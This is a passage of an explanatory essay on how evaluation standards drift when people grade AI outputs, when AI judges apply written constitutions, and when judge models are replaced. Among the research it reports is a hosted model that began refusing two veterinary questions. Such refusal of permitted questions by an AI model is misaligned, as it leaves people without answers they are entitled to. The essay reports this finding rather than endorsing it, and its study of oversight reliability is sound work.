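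The researchers used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels that it finds. Against the labels of people who had worked alone, GPT-4 scored 0.47 on average and Llama 0.44, but each model scored 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. For a label about health education by community organisations, GPT-4's score rose from 0.20 to 0.76, although its answers were the same.

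The lower figure also doesn't measure the model's true accuracy. The quotes were very open to interpretation, and people who labelled them independently agreed only to a low or moderate degree, so even an excellent labeller would have scored well below 1 against their majority. The experiment doesn't show whose labels were better, but the 0.79 is no evidence that the model was right, because its suggestions had helped to produce the labels used to test it.

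Labels from people who saw an AI's answer first may also inflate other models' scores. GPT-4 and Llama agreed with each other (0.62) more than either agreed with people working alone, so a test set that people built with GPT-4's help would probably raise Llama's score too.

### When the loop repeats

The experiment covered one round, but the pass-mark example from the start can illustrate what might happen over many. Suppose people's own pass mark is 70 and never changes, and each new model's pass mark ends up two points below the one used in the verdicts it learned from. The first model learns from people working alone, so its pass mark is 68. From then on, people see the current model's verdicts, move part of the way towards its pass mark, and produce the verdicts that train the next model.

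| How far raters move towards the model | 1st model | 10th model | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 68 | 68 | 68 |
| Half of the way | 68 | 66 | 66 |
| Nine tenths of the way | 68 | 57 | 50 |
| All the way | 68 | 50 | Keeps falling |

If raters move a share *a* of the way towards the AI's answer, the model's pass mark ends up 2 / (1 − *a*) points below their own. So the drift eventually stops if raters give their own view even a little weight and their own standard stays at 70, though the pass mark may fall a long way first.

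### Learning a bias from an AI

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested whether working with an AI changes people's own judgments. They showed 50 people sets of 12 faces, each for half a second, and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition network trained on their answers chose "more sad" for 65% of new sets.

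Another 50 people then judged 300 sets. For each set, they gave their own answer, saw the network's and could change theirs. When the network disagreed, they switched about a third of the time. Their first answers, given before they saw the network's answer for that set, also shifted, from 51% "more sad" in the first block of trials to 61% in the last. Asking raters to answer first can stop them copying the AI's answer, but these people still learned its bias.

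When people saw other people's answers instead of the network's, they switched in only 11% of disagreements, and their own answers did not become significantly more biased. One group saw the network's answers labelled as another person's, and another group saw a person's answers labelled as an AI's. Both of these groups became more biased, but less so than the people who knew they were working with the network. The network's influence thus came partly from its answers and partly from people's belief that an AI had given them.

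The network had exaggerated the first group's bias because their answers were noisy. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on correct labels and switched 3% of them to "more sad", its bias was 3%. When they trained it on random labels, 53% of which were "more sad", it gave that answer for every set, because the more common answer was always its best guess. Similarly, learners in the mathematical chains who pick the most probable hypothesis turn a slight preference into a large majority. Labels for subjective tasks contain a lot of noise, so a judge model trained on them could exaggerate its raters' slight bias in the same way.

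An AI can also improve people's judgment. In a second task, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots went from left to right. After they worked with a program that overstated the figure by about 25 points, they overestimated it by 2.7 points on average, compared with 0.6 at the start. After they worked with an accurate program, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. They believed the accurate program had influenced them more, although the researchers measured equal influence from both. Asking raters is therefore a poor way to find out whether an assistant has affected their standard.

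In both tasks, the AI was present while people learned from it. A third experiment, with 100 people, tested what happened after it was gone. On each trial, participants saw photographs of six people and chose who was most likely to be a financial manager. They then looked at pictures of financial managers made by the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed white men. Participants chose the white man 32% of the time before seeing these pictures and 38% afterwards, when no AI pictures were on the screen. People who had looked at abstract patterns instead showed no such rise.

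The bias therefore persisted at least briefly without the AI. Glickman and Sharot leave open how long it lasts, which matters for the pass-mark example. Suppose raters still move halfway towards the model when they see its verdicts, but in each generation their own pass mark also moves a tenth of the way towards the model's. Both pass marks then keep falling indefinitely, by about a third of a point per generation. Hiring new raters who had never worked with the model would bring the raters' pass mark back to 70.

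### Critiques that helped people find real flaws

Recursive reward modeling relies on AI help making people better judges, and an early test by OpenAI suggested that it can. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, asked people to criticise summaries of stories and articles. Some of these people also saw up to eight critiques written by a model, which they could use, edit or ignore. A typical critique pointed out that a summary had placed a story in a medieval kingdom without mentioning that the story took place in a video game.

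To check whether the extra criticisms were justified, the researchers had people write some summaries with a subtle, deliberate flaw. Raters found the planted flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% with it. The people who wrote these summaries also judged whether each criticism was valid, and accepted 73% of those from unaided raters and 71% of those from raters with help. The number of valid criticisms per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96 with help.

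The raters also became harsher. They criticised 78% of the model's own summaries when they saw critiques, compared with 54% without, and their average rating on a seven-point scale fell from 5.6 to 4.9. A developer who introduced the critiques between two versions of a model could record a fall of 0.7 points even if the summaries were equally good. Some of the fall is an improvement in the raters' judgment, because the planted flaws show that they had been missing problems. But the largest increase was in minor flaws, and the experiment can't separate noticing more flaws from treating small ones more severely.

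OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) acknowledged that summaries were an easy test, since people needed only about ten minutes to evaluate one. It also reported that the models were better at detecting that an answer was flawed than at explaining the flaw, and that this gap did not appear to shrink in larger models. Someone who relies on the critiques will therefore miss some flaws that the model could have detected.

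### Help that a rater can check

Raters in both experiments readily accepted the AI's material. Saunders's raters edited only 15% of the critiques they used. But the material differed in how easily raters could check it. If the critique is that a summary leaves out the video game, the rater can easily check by rereading the passage. A suggestion that a quote belongs under "Trust, Rapport, & Relationships" comes with no reason, and rereading the quote won't settle how broadly to apply that label. The rater can only compare the model's interpretation with their own, which may not be very firm.

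People can miss errors even when every answer is either right or wrong. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, so they knew where the errors were. People caught 82% of the errors that looked like typing mistakes and about 77% of the figures that came from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required them to apply the definitions at the bottom of the screen. Raters' ability to check answers thus depends on their knowledge as well as on the kind of help they get.

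Beck and colleagues also required people in some groups to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected one. These people rejected fewer figures, including fewer wrong ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, because they also rejected fewer correct figures, but the difference disappeared in a fuller statistical analysis. For drift, the direction of the effect matters more than its size, because every rater has a reason to lean towards the AI if rejecting a suggestion takes more work than accepting it.

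A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference. Whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong did not matter either. Attitudes towards AI mattered more. About 1,200 participants had answered questions about AI a week earlier, and those who viewed it less favourably were more accurate, mainly because they let fewer errors through. However, four of the seven suggestions that counted towards accuracy in this study were wrong. Sceptics also rejected more correct figures, so their advantage would be smaller with an AI that was usually right.

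An AI assistant's criticisms may shift a rater's standard even when the rater can check them, by drawing attention to some kinds of flaw more than others. Suppose a rater takes off a point for each flaw they notice and is comparing two answers. The first has two factual errors but leaves nothing out, while the second has no errors but omits three important points. Alone, the rater notices half of the errors and a quarter of the omissions, so on average the first answer loses 1 point and the second loses 0.75. With help from an assistant that is good at spotting omissions, the rater notices three quarters of them. The second answer now loses 2.25 points on average, and the rater prefers the first, despite its errors. Every criticism was true and easy to verify, but a reward model trained on these choices would learn to value completeness more and accuracy less.

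This could happen with real critiques. Most of the critiques Saunders's model wrote were about omissions, and raters' criticisms of omissions increased more than their criticisms of inaccuracies.

### Whether raters adopt an AI's criteria

Recent studies suggest several ways AI could change the criteria people apply, but there is little evidence that raters have adopted an AI's criteria.

An institution's criteria can change even if no individual's do. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) studied reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference. A detection tool had classified 21% of about 75,000 reviews as AI-generated. The researchers compared about 18,000 reviews of papers that had received one review from a person and one from a model. The AI reviews focused less on clarity and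 significance and more on reproducibility and scalability, and their scores were about one point higher.

Both kinds of review covered the same papers, so the papers' quality can't explain the gap in scores. If the gap is the same across the conference, AI reviews raised the average score by about 0.2 points while human reviewers kept their old standard. The result depends on the detection tool and on a language model that sorted the reviews' comments into categories. It also describes what models score highly, so it can't show whether human reviewers are learning to score the same things highly.

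Raters may reward features of AI writing without meaning to. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed ratings that 1,396 people gave to 29,347 answers from 21 models. The participants had said beforehand how much they cared about qualities such as factuality and helpfulness. An answer's length, formatting and use of refusal language predicted the ratings at least as well as the researchers' measures of those qualities did. This may be partly because the measures were poor, since they relied on simple features of the text. People who had asked for shorter answers did give length less weight. Still, if a model produces long, heavily formatted answers, raters may favour them and the next model may learn to write more of them.

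People's opinions about AI writing are a weak safeguard against this. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), raters tended to prefer scientific texts that a model had improved, especially for their clarity and excitement, although they often preferred the original too. The five participants interviewed afterwards were generally negative about AI writing, but they had rated the texts without knowing for certain which came from a model. The prompts had often asked the model for clarity, so part of the preference may reflect better writing.

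Finding out where a text came from can also shift evaluators' criteria away from AI writing. The writers in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) learned that the passages they had preferred were AI-made. Some then questioned their idea of good writing, and many lost confidence in their ability to tell good AI writing from human writing. They began to define the purpose of writing by the process and intention behind it instead of its aesthetic quality, and AI text can't easily meet that new standard.

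None of these studies measured how the same people weighed different qualities before and after working with an AI assistant. A direct test would need to do that, include a comparison group without an assistant, and measure the weights again some weeks later.

### Scientists who rated the same idea twice

One study measured researchers' criteria twice, though the AI supplied the ideas being rated, not verdicts on them. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate seven research ideas on two occasions, typically about three weeks apart. A language model generated six of the ideas. The seventh, a human-written idea based on a recent paper, was the same both times, which the participants did not know in advance.

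The average rating of the repeated idea rose by 0.44 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.12 to 1.01, so the rise could be due to chance. Individuals' ratings were so inconsistent that only a change of more than about 4.4 points would clearly show that someone had changed their mind. The weights that participants gave to originality, clarity and other qualities did not change significantly. Despite the paper's title, these results are better evidence of inconsistency in scientists' ratings than of a drift in their standards in one direction.

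The inconsistency still matters for anyone who trains an AI on such ratings. Zhang and colleagues adjusted an AI evaluator to match the first round of ratings and had it choose the AI ideas for the second round. The new ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the first set, but after the researchers subtracted each person's change on the repeated idea, the gain became a loss of 0.16 points, with a confidence interval from −0.77 to 0.45. They concluded that the apparent improvement had disappeared. However, one repeated idea per person is a noisy measure of how their standard has changed, which makes the interval wide enough to include the original gain, so the results can't show whether the ideas improved.

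The study also can't show that AI caused the rise, because every participant saw AI ideas and there was no comparison group. The researchers checked whether the order of the ideas, the time between rounds, the time of day or the participant's seniority explained the rise, and none did. Participants rated the human ideas substantially higher than the AI ideas in both rounds, so reading the weaker AI ideas may have made the human-written one look better. Participants may also have become more familiar with the rating scales, and people can change their criteria simply by grading.

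## Written principles read by different AI judges

Raters' criteria can shift unnoticed, partly because the criteria exist only in the raters' heads. AI companies now write down their criteria at length. Anthropic published a *constitution*, a document of principles for its Claude models, in 2023 and a new one in January 2026. OpenAI has a similar document, the Model Spec. The wording stays the same for every reader, but a person or model still has to apply it to particular answers, and the next model learns from that interpretation.

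### How a document becomes training data

Anthropic introduced its Constitutional AI method in 2022. According to *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025), the process begins with a model trained to be helpful answering a set of harmful requests. A copy of the model criticises each answer using one principle drawn at random from the constitution, and the model rewrites the answer. After several rounds, the developers train a new model on the rewritten answers.

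The new model then writes pairs of answers, and a judge model picks the one that better fits a randomly drawn principle. Under one principle, the judge picks the response that a "wise, ethical, polite, and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The final model learns from these picks through reinforcement learning. The constitution therefore affects the final model only through a model's critiques and choices.

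Developers can give a new model the written principles to judge from, or they can train it on the old judge's verdicts. Suppose the drafters had a pass mark of 70 in mind, and each new judge misses its target by a random amount with a standard deviation of 3 points. The target is 70 for a judge that works from the principles and the previous judge's pass mark for one trained on verdicts. The table shows the standard deviation of the gap between two judges' pass marks.

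| Design | Neighbouring judges | First judge and tenth successor |
|---|---|---|
| Each judge rereads the text | 4.2 points | 4.2 points |
| Each judge learns from the last one's verdicts | 3.0 points | 9.5 points |

A developer who compared only neighbouring judges would choose the design that drifts more.

Rereading the written principles prevents errors from adding up only if each judge's errors are independent of the last one's. A judge model's reading of a word such as "harm" comes from its training text, and each new model learns from newer text. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) quotes researchers who tested the single principle of doing what is good for humanity and expected a model's interpretation of it to be "culture-bound" and "likely to vary by language and era". If successive models' interpretations shift further in the same direction, the standard will drift even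 though each model rereads it.

The two designs also overlap in practice. In Constitutional AI, the judge can be a copy of the model in training. If developers build the next model from that one or from text it wrote, the next model will have learned some of the earlier interpretation before it applies the constitution itself.

Caputo argues that one model probably applies a principle more uniformly than a crowd of people, who get tired and understand words differently. But a crowd's different readings would better represent the edge cases. The model's uniformity also holds only within a generation, because when one judge gives every verdict, replacing it changes every reading at once.

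### Five judges and 56 rules

He and colleagues measured how much the interpretation of a written principle depends on which model reads it. They turned each of 56 principles from Anthropic's 2023 constitution into a requirement, such as "Your response must minimize overall threats to humanity". Five open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families then judged whether a chatbot's answers in real conversations met each requirement.

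The researchers measured disagreement by *entropy*. If a share P(y) of the judges gives the verdict y, then

entropy = −Σ P(y) × log₂ P(y), summed over the possible verdicts

If four of five judges rate an answer compliant and one rates it noncompliant, the entropy of their verdicts is −(0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2), or about 0.72. A three-to-two split gives 0.97, and a unanimous verdict gives 0. Entropy would stay at 0 if all five judges became more lenient together, so it can't detect shared drift.

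For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one of the five judges dissented in more than half of the conversations. For two rules, one about equality and fair treatment and one about desiring only humanity's benefit, this happened in more than 85%. Because a single dissenter counts as disagreement, the panel would disagree on half of the conversations even if each judge independently departed from the usual reading only 13% of the time. But five judges flipping coins would disagree on 94%, so the verdicts on those two rules were not far from guesswork.

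Rewording the principles as "Your response must" statements probably added to the disagreement. Anthropic's original principles were written for choosing the better of two answers. The reworded ones require a threshold for passing, which the constitution didn't include, so each judge had to choose its own. Many of the conversations may also have had little to do with the rule, and He and colleagues note that Constitutional AI has no step for checking whether a principle applies.

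All five models tended to read rules broadly, but the tendency varied by model and by rule. A narrow reading of "minimize harm", for example, covers physical injury, while a broad one also covers emotional harm and damage to reputation. All five models favoured a broad reading of a rule about existential risks to humanity, but most favoured a narrow reading of a rule against toxicity, racism and sexism.

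### Telling the judges how to read

Courts face the same problem and have conventions for it. The researchers turned 12 of these conventions into instructions for the AI judge. One was to keep to the rule's literal words, which lawyers call textualism, and another was to follow the rule's purpose, which they call purposivism. The other ten came from more specific conventions, known as canons.

They tested the instructions on the five rules with the most disagreement, using 5,000 conversations. For every rule, entropy was highest or close to it when the judges had no instruction. Many of the instructions helped with a rule against unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few helped with the rule about humanity's benefit.

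An interpretive instruction kept alongside the written principles may help successive judges read them alike. But the instruction also helps set the standard, because a judge who reads the principles literally and one who reads them for their purpose can reach opposite verdicts on the same answer. The instruction also needs interpreting. Caputo cites the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, who observed that canons of interpretation are themselves general rules and cannot settle their own meaning.

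### Rewriting the rules until the judges agree

Rewording the rules instead of changing the judge reduced disagreement further. He and colleagues had a small language model propose new wordings for five rules. A judge model interpreted each wording under 12 different instructions, and the researchers favoured the wordings that produced the least disagreement.

| Original requirement | Revised requirement | Entropy before | Entropy after |
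|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Not promote or condone them | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, property and other rights | Not infringe upon them | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Contain nothing that violates it | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| Minimize overall threats to humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks | 0.41 | 0.03 |
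| Minimize long-term risks for humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce those risks | 0.34 | 0.02 |

Seven people compared the old and new wordings, and for each rule in the table most of them saw no substantial change in meaning. Yet the first three revisions all turn a duty to do something into a ban on doing the opposite. An answer that lists the price of slaves in ancient Rome without comment may break the original rule about slavery, but it doesn't break the new one. Most ordinary answers satisfy a ban without any effort, which probably explains part of the agreement. (He and colleagues mention the shift in the rule on torture and slavery, but their discussion has the two versions the wrong way round.)

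Selecting for agreement among judges can make a written standard drift towards requirements that are easy to check and meet. He and colleagues acknowledge that consistent verdicts may not match what the drafters intended.

When they only prompted the small model, each round of rewriting began from the previous round's wording, as in the telephone game. When they trained it by reinforcement learning, they penalised it for moving away from the original text, and people noticed fewer changes of meaning.

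### The same rule in a longer document

A judge can also interpret the same rule differently depending on which other rules appear with it. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tested six judge models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, on 500 conversations and 57 rules simplified from OpenAI's Model Spec. Each judge assessed the conversations against one rule at a time, then against all 57 in a single prompt, giving a verdict on each rule.

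Depending on the judge, 37 to 45 of the 57 rules (64.9% to 78.9%) had a significantly different violation rate when the judge was given all the rules together instead of one at a time. Almost all of the changes were towards leniency. In one conversation, a parent asked whether melatonin was safe for a ten-year-old, and the chatbot gave a dose and said it would probably try it. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke the rule against regulated advice when it was given only that rule, but found no violation when it was given all 57.

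Many of the largest changes concerned style, such as a rule to be warm. But all six judges also found fewer violations of a rule that Liao and colleagues describe as critical to safety, which forbids the model from pursuing objectives other than those it was given.

They also checked whether the judges' overall verdicts agreed with their verdicts on single rules. An answer that breaks any one rule breaks the set, so the overall verdict should match the strictest single-rule verdict. The two didn't match in roughly 10% to 30% of conversations when there were two rules, and in 40% to 80% when there were all 57.

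Part of that growth could come from random error. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of sound answers on each rule, independently, would flag 2% of them under at least one of two rules and 44% under at least one of 57. In that case, the overall verdict could be the more accurate one. Comparing individual rules avoids this problem, so it is better evidence that the judges interpret a rule differently when it appears with others.

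The lenient reading may be right. Lawyers also read a provision in light of the whole text, and a rule to be thorough reasonably softens a rule to be concise. Liao and colleagues object that the judge does this softening internally, without anyone having decided which rule should yield.

The researchers tried requiring a verdict on every rule before the overall one, which made three judges more consistent and two less consistent. They also trained one judge, Gemma 4 31B, to bring its overall verdicts into line with its single-rule verdicts, which cut its mismatch rate from 71% to 38%. They note that they could equally have trained the single-rule verdicts to match the overall ones. Either choice would make the judge consistent, but the first keeps the stricter standard and the second adopts the more lenient one.

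Liao and colleagues also had models rewrite the whole set of rules, as He and colleagues had done with single rules. The two best versions, which added explicit priorities and exemptions, removed the mismatch in 17.8% and 21.4% of new conversations and introduced one in 4.0%. They recommend that people check any such revision.

The practical risk of drift comes from documents getting longer. Early constitutions were fairly simple lists, while the current ones from OpenAI and Anthropic are longer and arrange their principles by priority. If a developer adds 20 rules on new subjects, or shows the judge the whole document instead of drawing one principle at a time, the judge may apply the old rules less strictly even though their wording hasn't changed.

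### One text, successive versions of a judge

He and colleagues compared models that were available at the same time, and Liao and colleagues compared two ways of prompting the same model, so neither study shows a standard changing over time. Their results do show that the same text can be read in many ways, and a new judge could therefore read it differently from the old one. Testing for drift would require giving the same constitution to successive versions of a judge, and no published study appears to have done this.

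*Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) had older and newer models review the same small set of research papers. Under one version of the written instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 95% of the papers and the newer Opus 5.5 accepted 21%. An older Gemini model accepted 92% and a newer one accepted 29%. The researchers then told the Claude models that about 30% of submissions are accepted and that their ratings should reflect this. Opus 4.6 accepted 92% and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%. Nineteen papers got a worse verdict from the newer model and none got a better one.

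The smallest gap between the two Claude models was 43 points, under a shorter system prompt. The models applied different standards even when given the same wording and a stated quota. With only about two dozen papers, the exact size of the gap is uncertain, but its direction is not. The newer model was stricter, but the result doesn't show which model judged the papers better.

How much such a change matters depends on its form. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) models a judge's score for an item x as

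score = g(w · z(x) + b)

Here z(x) lists how well the item does on each criterion, w holds each criterion's weight, b is a constant, and g is an increasing function that converts the total to the judge's scale. If only b changes, the new judge is stricter or more lenient but ranks everything in the same order, so a developer can convert old scores to new ones.

If a new judge weights the criteria differently, its overall scores can't be calculated from the old judge's overall scores. Suppose one paper scores 8 for soundness and 4 for novelty, and another scores 4 and 8. A judge that weights the criteria equally gives both papers a 6. A successor that puts 70% of the weight on soundness gives them 6.8 and 5.2, so an old score of 6 could correspond to either new score.

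Some of the difference between versions is noise. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 each ranked the same ten systems and disagreed about the order of roughly 5 of the 45 pairs. But each judge also reversed about 4% or 5% of its own verdicts when rerun on the same items. Without such reruns, a comparison of two versions will count some noise as drift.

Keeping the same model version does not fully prevent drift either. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) tested a hosted model on the same moral questions in June and August, under the same version name. By August, one component of the model's bias had halved, another was exactly the same, and the model had begun to refuse two veterinary questions. The researchers conclude that a company can change how it runs a model without changing the model's name. They advise recording the date of each test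 and repeating a fixed set of questions.

### How courts keep a text's meaning in place

For centuries, successive judges have applied the same legal texts. Caputo argues that legal theory and AI alignment share the problem of controlling decisions about cases nobody foresaw. In Hart's account, a rule such as "no vehicles in the park" has a core of clear cases and a fringe of doubtful ones. Judges settle the doubtful cases one by one, and each decision becomes a precedent that guides later judges, so the rule's meaning becomes more definite over time.

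Legal precedent resembles the design in which each judge learns from earlier verdicts, and it can drift too. The US Supreme Court once let the government restrict speech that posed a "clear and present danger", but later replaced that test with "imminent lawless action". Later courts, however, can read the text of the law, the facts of every earlier case and the reasons for each decision, not just the verdict. He et al. add that higher courts can correct an interpretation and legislatures can rewrite an unclear law. Constitutional AI has no equivalent of either, and no record of what the drafters meant.

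Lawyers also disagree about whether a text's meaning should stay fixed. Originalists hold that it should keep its original meaning. William Eskridge argued in 1987 that courts should interpret statutes "dynamically", in light of present society. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that a value can stay the same while the practices that serve it change. Caputo illustrates this with piety, which may require people to cover their heads in prayer or to uncover them. On that view, some new readings are faithful to the text, and people who revise their criteria while grading can similarly claim to be faithful to the original standard.

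Either position requires somebody to choose it, but when a developer replaces one judge model with another, the interpretation of the principles may change with no stated reason and no chance to appeal. An originalist developer might keep the first judge model as a record of the original interpretation. However, Singh and colleagues found that judges they trained on older models' answers were less accurate on newer models' answers, so the first judge would probably become less reliable as the answers changed.

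### Adding human decisions on worked cases

Caputo proposes supplementing a constitution with human decisions about particular cases, drawn from varied settings and cultures. Anthropic has already used an online platform, Polis, to let about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles. Caputo would have a model generate test cases for the principles people choose, including cases where two principles conflict. People would then decide the cases and give their reasons. When people who started from different principles reach the same outcome, later judges could use the decision as a fixed point.

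This idea follows the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argues that people can agree on an outcome without agreeing on the theory behind it. Caputo also builds on a University of Washington project that collects cases for AI systems to reason from. Legal experts named the features that mattered in real questions, such as a user's location, and a language model varied them to produce more cases. Caputo objects that the experts' choice of features leaves out other people's views. When he described the project, nobody had used its cases to train a language model, so their effect on a judge's readings was unknown.

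Worked cases would show a new judge where people drew the line, which a principle alone can't do. But Sunstein concedes that any two cases are alike and different in countless ways, so a judge still has to decide which similarities count. If a person rules that a chatbot should not recommend a melatonin dose to a ten-year-old's parent, a judge model could take the ruling to be about children, medicines or doses.

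The source of the decisions would matter more with each generation. Caputo suggests that each application of a principle should feed back into the system and make the principle's meaning more definite. If those applications include the judge model's own verdicts, the stock of cases becomes a transmission chain, and the model verdicts would come to outnumber the human decisions, as generated data outnumbered real data in the averaging example. Developers could guard against this by recording who decided each case and letting human decisions overrule the model's, much as a higher court's rulings bind the courts below it.

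## People who change their criteria while grading

People who write their own criteria often find out what they meant only by grading, so they can face the same problem of interpretation as a judge model that applies a constitution someone else wrote.

### Nine developers and a hundred tweets

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) introduced EvalGen, a tool for developers who want automatic checks on a language model's outputs. GPT-4 suggests criteria in plain words, which the developer can edit, delete or add to. GPT-4 then writes several candidate checks for each criterion, some as short programs and others as prompts that ask a language model for a yes or no. While the checks run, the developer marks outputs good or bad, and for each criterion, EvalGen keeps the check that best fits those marks.

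Two figures measure the fit. *Coverage* is the share of bad outputs that the checks fail, and the *false failure rate* is the share of good outputs that they fail by mistake:

alignment = 2 × coverage × (1 − false failure rate) / (coverage + 1 − false failure rate)

In a trial on 100 product descriptions, EvalGen used marks for 16 of them to choose four checks. These checks caught 73% of the bad descriptions and wrongly failed 39% of the good ones, for an alignment of 66%. An earlier, fully automatic system reached 54% with nine checks. The researchers had marked all 100 descriptions themselves and treated those marks as settled.

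In a study of nine people who build products with language models, each used EvalGen for up to 40 minutes, and the study found that marks are rarely settled. The participants checked GPT-3.5-Turbo's work on 100 tweets. The model had been told to pick out up to three well-known entities from each tweet, describe each in a sentence and not extract hashtags.

Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a kind of bad output they had not thought of, and the same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two participants, for example, began with the rule that every entity must be a proper noun, but after seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most of them were. Another participant noticed that the model sometimes copied a hashtag and sometimes wrote "Nike" for "#Nike", and had to decide whether dropping the symbol was enough. "I think it's hard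 to know until you see it," this participant said.

Shankar and colleagues use the term *criteria drift* for people changing their criteria while grading. People need criteria to grade outputs, but the grading itself helps them work out what those criteria are. Grading a few outputs before choosing any criteria didn't prevent the drift, and some people went back and changed earlier marks.

Small changes to a grading criterion can have large effects on the pass rate. Suppose each output names three entities, and each entity has an 80% chance of being a proper noun. About 51% of outputs pass if all three must be proper nouns, and about 90% pass if two are enough. A developer who relaxed the rule halfway through a batch would see the pass rate rise sharply even though the model had not changed.

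Graders who try to be consistent can hide changes in their criteria. One participant twice marked an output bad to match earlier marks, without believing it was bad. Such marks reflect a standard the person no longer holds, and EvalGen would choose its checks to fit them.

Two people can also write the same criterion and mean different things by it. All nine participants had a criterion against hashtags. One did not want the model to extract Nike from "#Nike" at all, while another wanted the name without the symbol. EvalGen gave both of them a program that looked for the # character, which matched the second person's marks but not the first's. Asked whether the checks matched their marks, the nine participants gave an average rating of 3.8 on a scale from 1 to 7.

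### Can anyone fix criteria in advance?

Shankar and colleagues conclude that people cannot fully determine their criteria before judging some outputs. They acknowledge that people might settle on fixed criteria after an hour or two of grading, but doubt it. The participants had changed their criteria to suit the outputs they saw, so new outputs could lead them to change the criteria again. The researchers compare this to courts, whose criteria keep developing as new cases arrive, and to teachers who update a marking scheme to reflect common errors.

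This is plausible, but nobody in the study graded for long enough to test it. The evidence comes from nine volunteers doing one task, and the researchers did not count how many marks changed. Some criteria can also be fixed in advance. The prompt asked for a bulleted list, so a grader could know before seeing any output that a paragraph would break that rule. The problem mainly affects criteria that depend on judgment, where developers most want a person's opinion.

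Changing criteria make it harder to compare successive models. Levari's participants only moved a threshold along a fixed scale, but EvalGen's users also changed which qualities counted. If raters adapt their criteria to each new model's outputs, one model's score may reflect qualities that raters didn't look for in its predecessor. Shankar and colleagues suggest that developers may need to ask people to regrade, or rethink their criteria, whenever the outputs change. Freezing the criteria would make the scores comparable, but the developer would lose whatever the raters had learned.

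### Concepts that widen

Whole disciplines can change their criteria in the same way. Haslam argued in *Concept Creep* (2016) that psychology's concepts of harm, including abuse, bullying, trauma and prejudice, had expanded in recent decades. In the 1970s, bullying meant repeated, intentional aggression by a child against a weaker child. Psychologists later applied the word to adults in workplaces and to messages sent online. Haslam calls this expansion to new kinds of behaviour *horizontal* creep. Psychologists also stopped requiring that the behaviour be repeated or intentional, and he calls this expansion to less severe cases *vertical* creep.

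When serious faults become rare and raters start flagging milder ones, the change resembles vertical creep. An EvalGen user who adds a criterion for a newly discovered kind of bad output widens the concept of a bad output horizontally. The participants who relaxed the proper-noun rule did the opposite, which *Have the concepts of 'anxiety' and 'depression' been normalized or pathologized?* describes as deflation or contraction.

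People disagree about whether concept creep is good. *Development and validation of the Harm Concept Breadth Scale* gives two explanations for why Western societies pay more attention to harm even as life in them appears to be getting safer. Either people have learned to notice suffering that earlier generations ignored, or they have become over-sensitive. Both explanations fit the same change in how people use the words, so evidence that a concept has widened cannot show which is right. Likewise, evidence that a rater's standard has moved cannot show whether the change is an improvement.

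### The case for refinement

Philosophers have long defended adjusting rules and judgments to each other. In *The New Riddle of Induction*, a lecture from the 1950s on what justifies drawing conclusions about new cases from old ones, Nelson Goodman wrote that people amend a rule if it leads to an inference they are unwilling to accept, and reject an inference if it breaks a rule they are unwilling to amend. This is circular, but Goodman called the circle virtuous because he thought agreement between rules and particular inferences was the only justification either needed.

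John Rawls applied the idea to morality in 1971 and called it *reflective equilibrium*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that a person starts with *considered judgments*, made when they are calm and well informed and have nothing to gain from the answer. They then look for principles that explain those judgments. When a principle and a judgment conflict, they can revise either. In the *wide* version, which Rawls favoured, they also consider rival principles and the arguments for them. Even firm convictions, such as opposition to racial discrimination, are only "provisional fixed points".

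EvalGen's users did something similar in 40 minutes. Some relaxed the proper-noun rule to fit their judgment of the outputs, while one participant marked down outputs they considered acceptable to stay consistent with earlier marks. On this view, a rater's first criteria have no special authority, because the rater knew less when writing them.

Raters have more reason to change their criteria when outputs improve. Suppose they have only seen summaries of scientific papers that go through the sections in order, and they grade them for accuracy, coverage and length. Then a model writes a summary that begins by pointing out that the paper's main claim rests on eleven patients. Nobody had made this a criterion because no earlier summary had done it. If the raters start to mark down summaries that miss such weaknesses, their standard has changed with no obvious loss. Keeping the original three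 criteria would only limit the standard to what older models could do.

But reflective equilibrium does not justify every change. The philosopher Catherine Elgin holds that people should not give up their initial commitments without reason. The participants who relaxed the proper-noun rule may have realised it was needlessly strict, or they may have become used to a mediocre model. Either way, their rule would have ended up matching their judgments.

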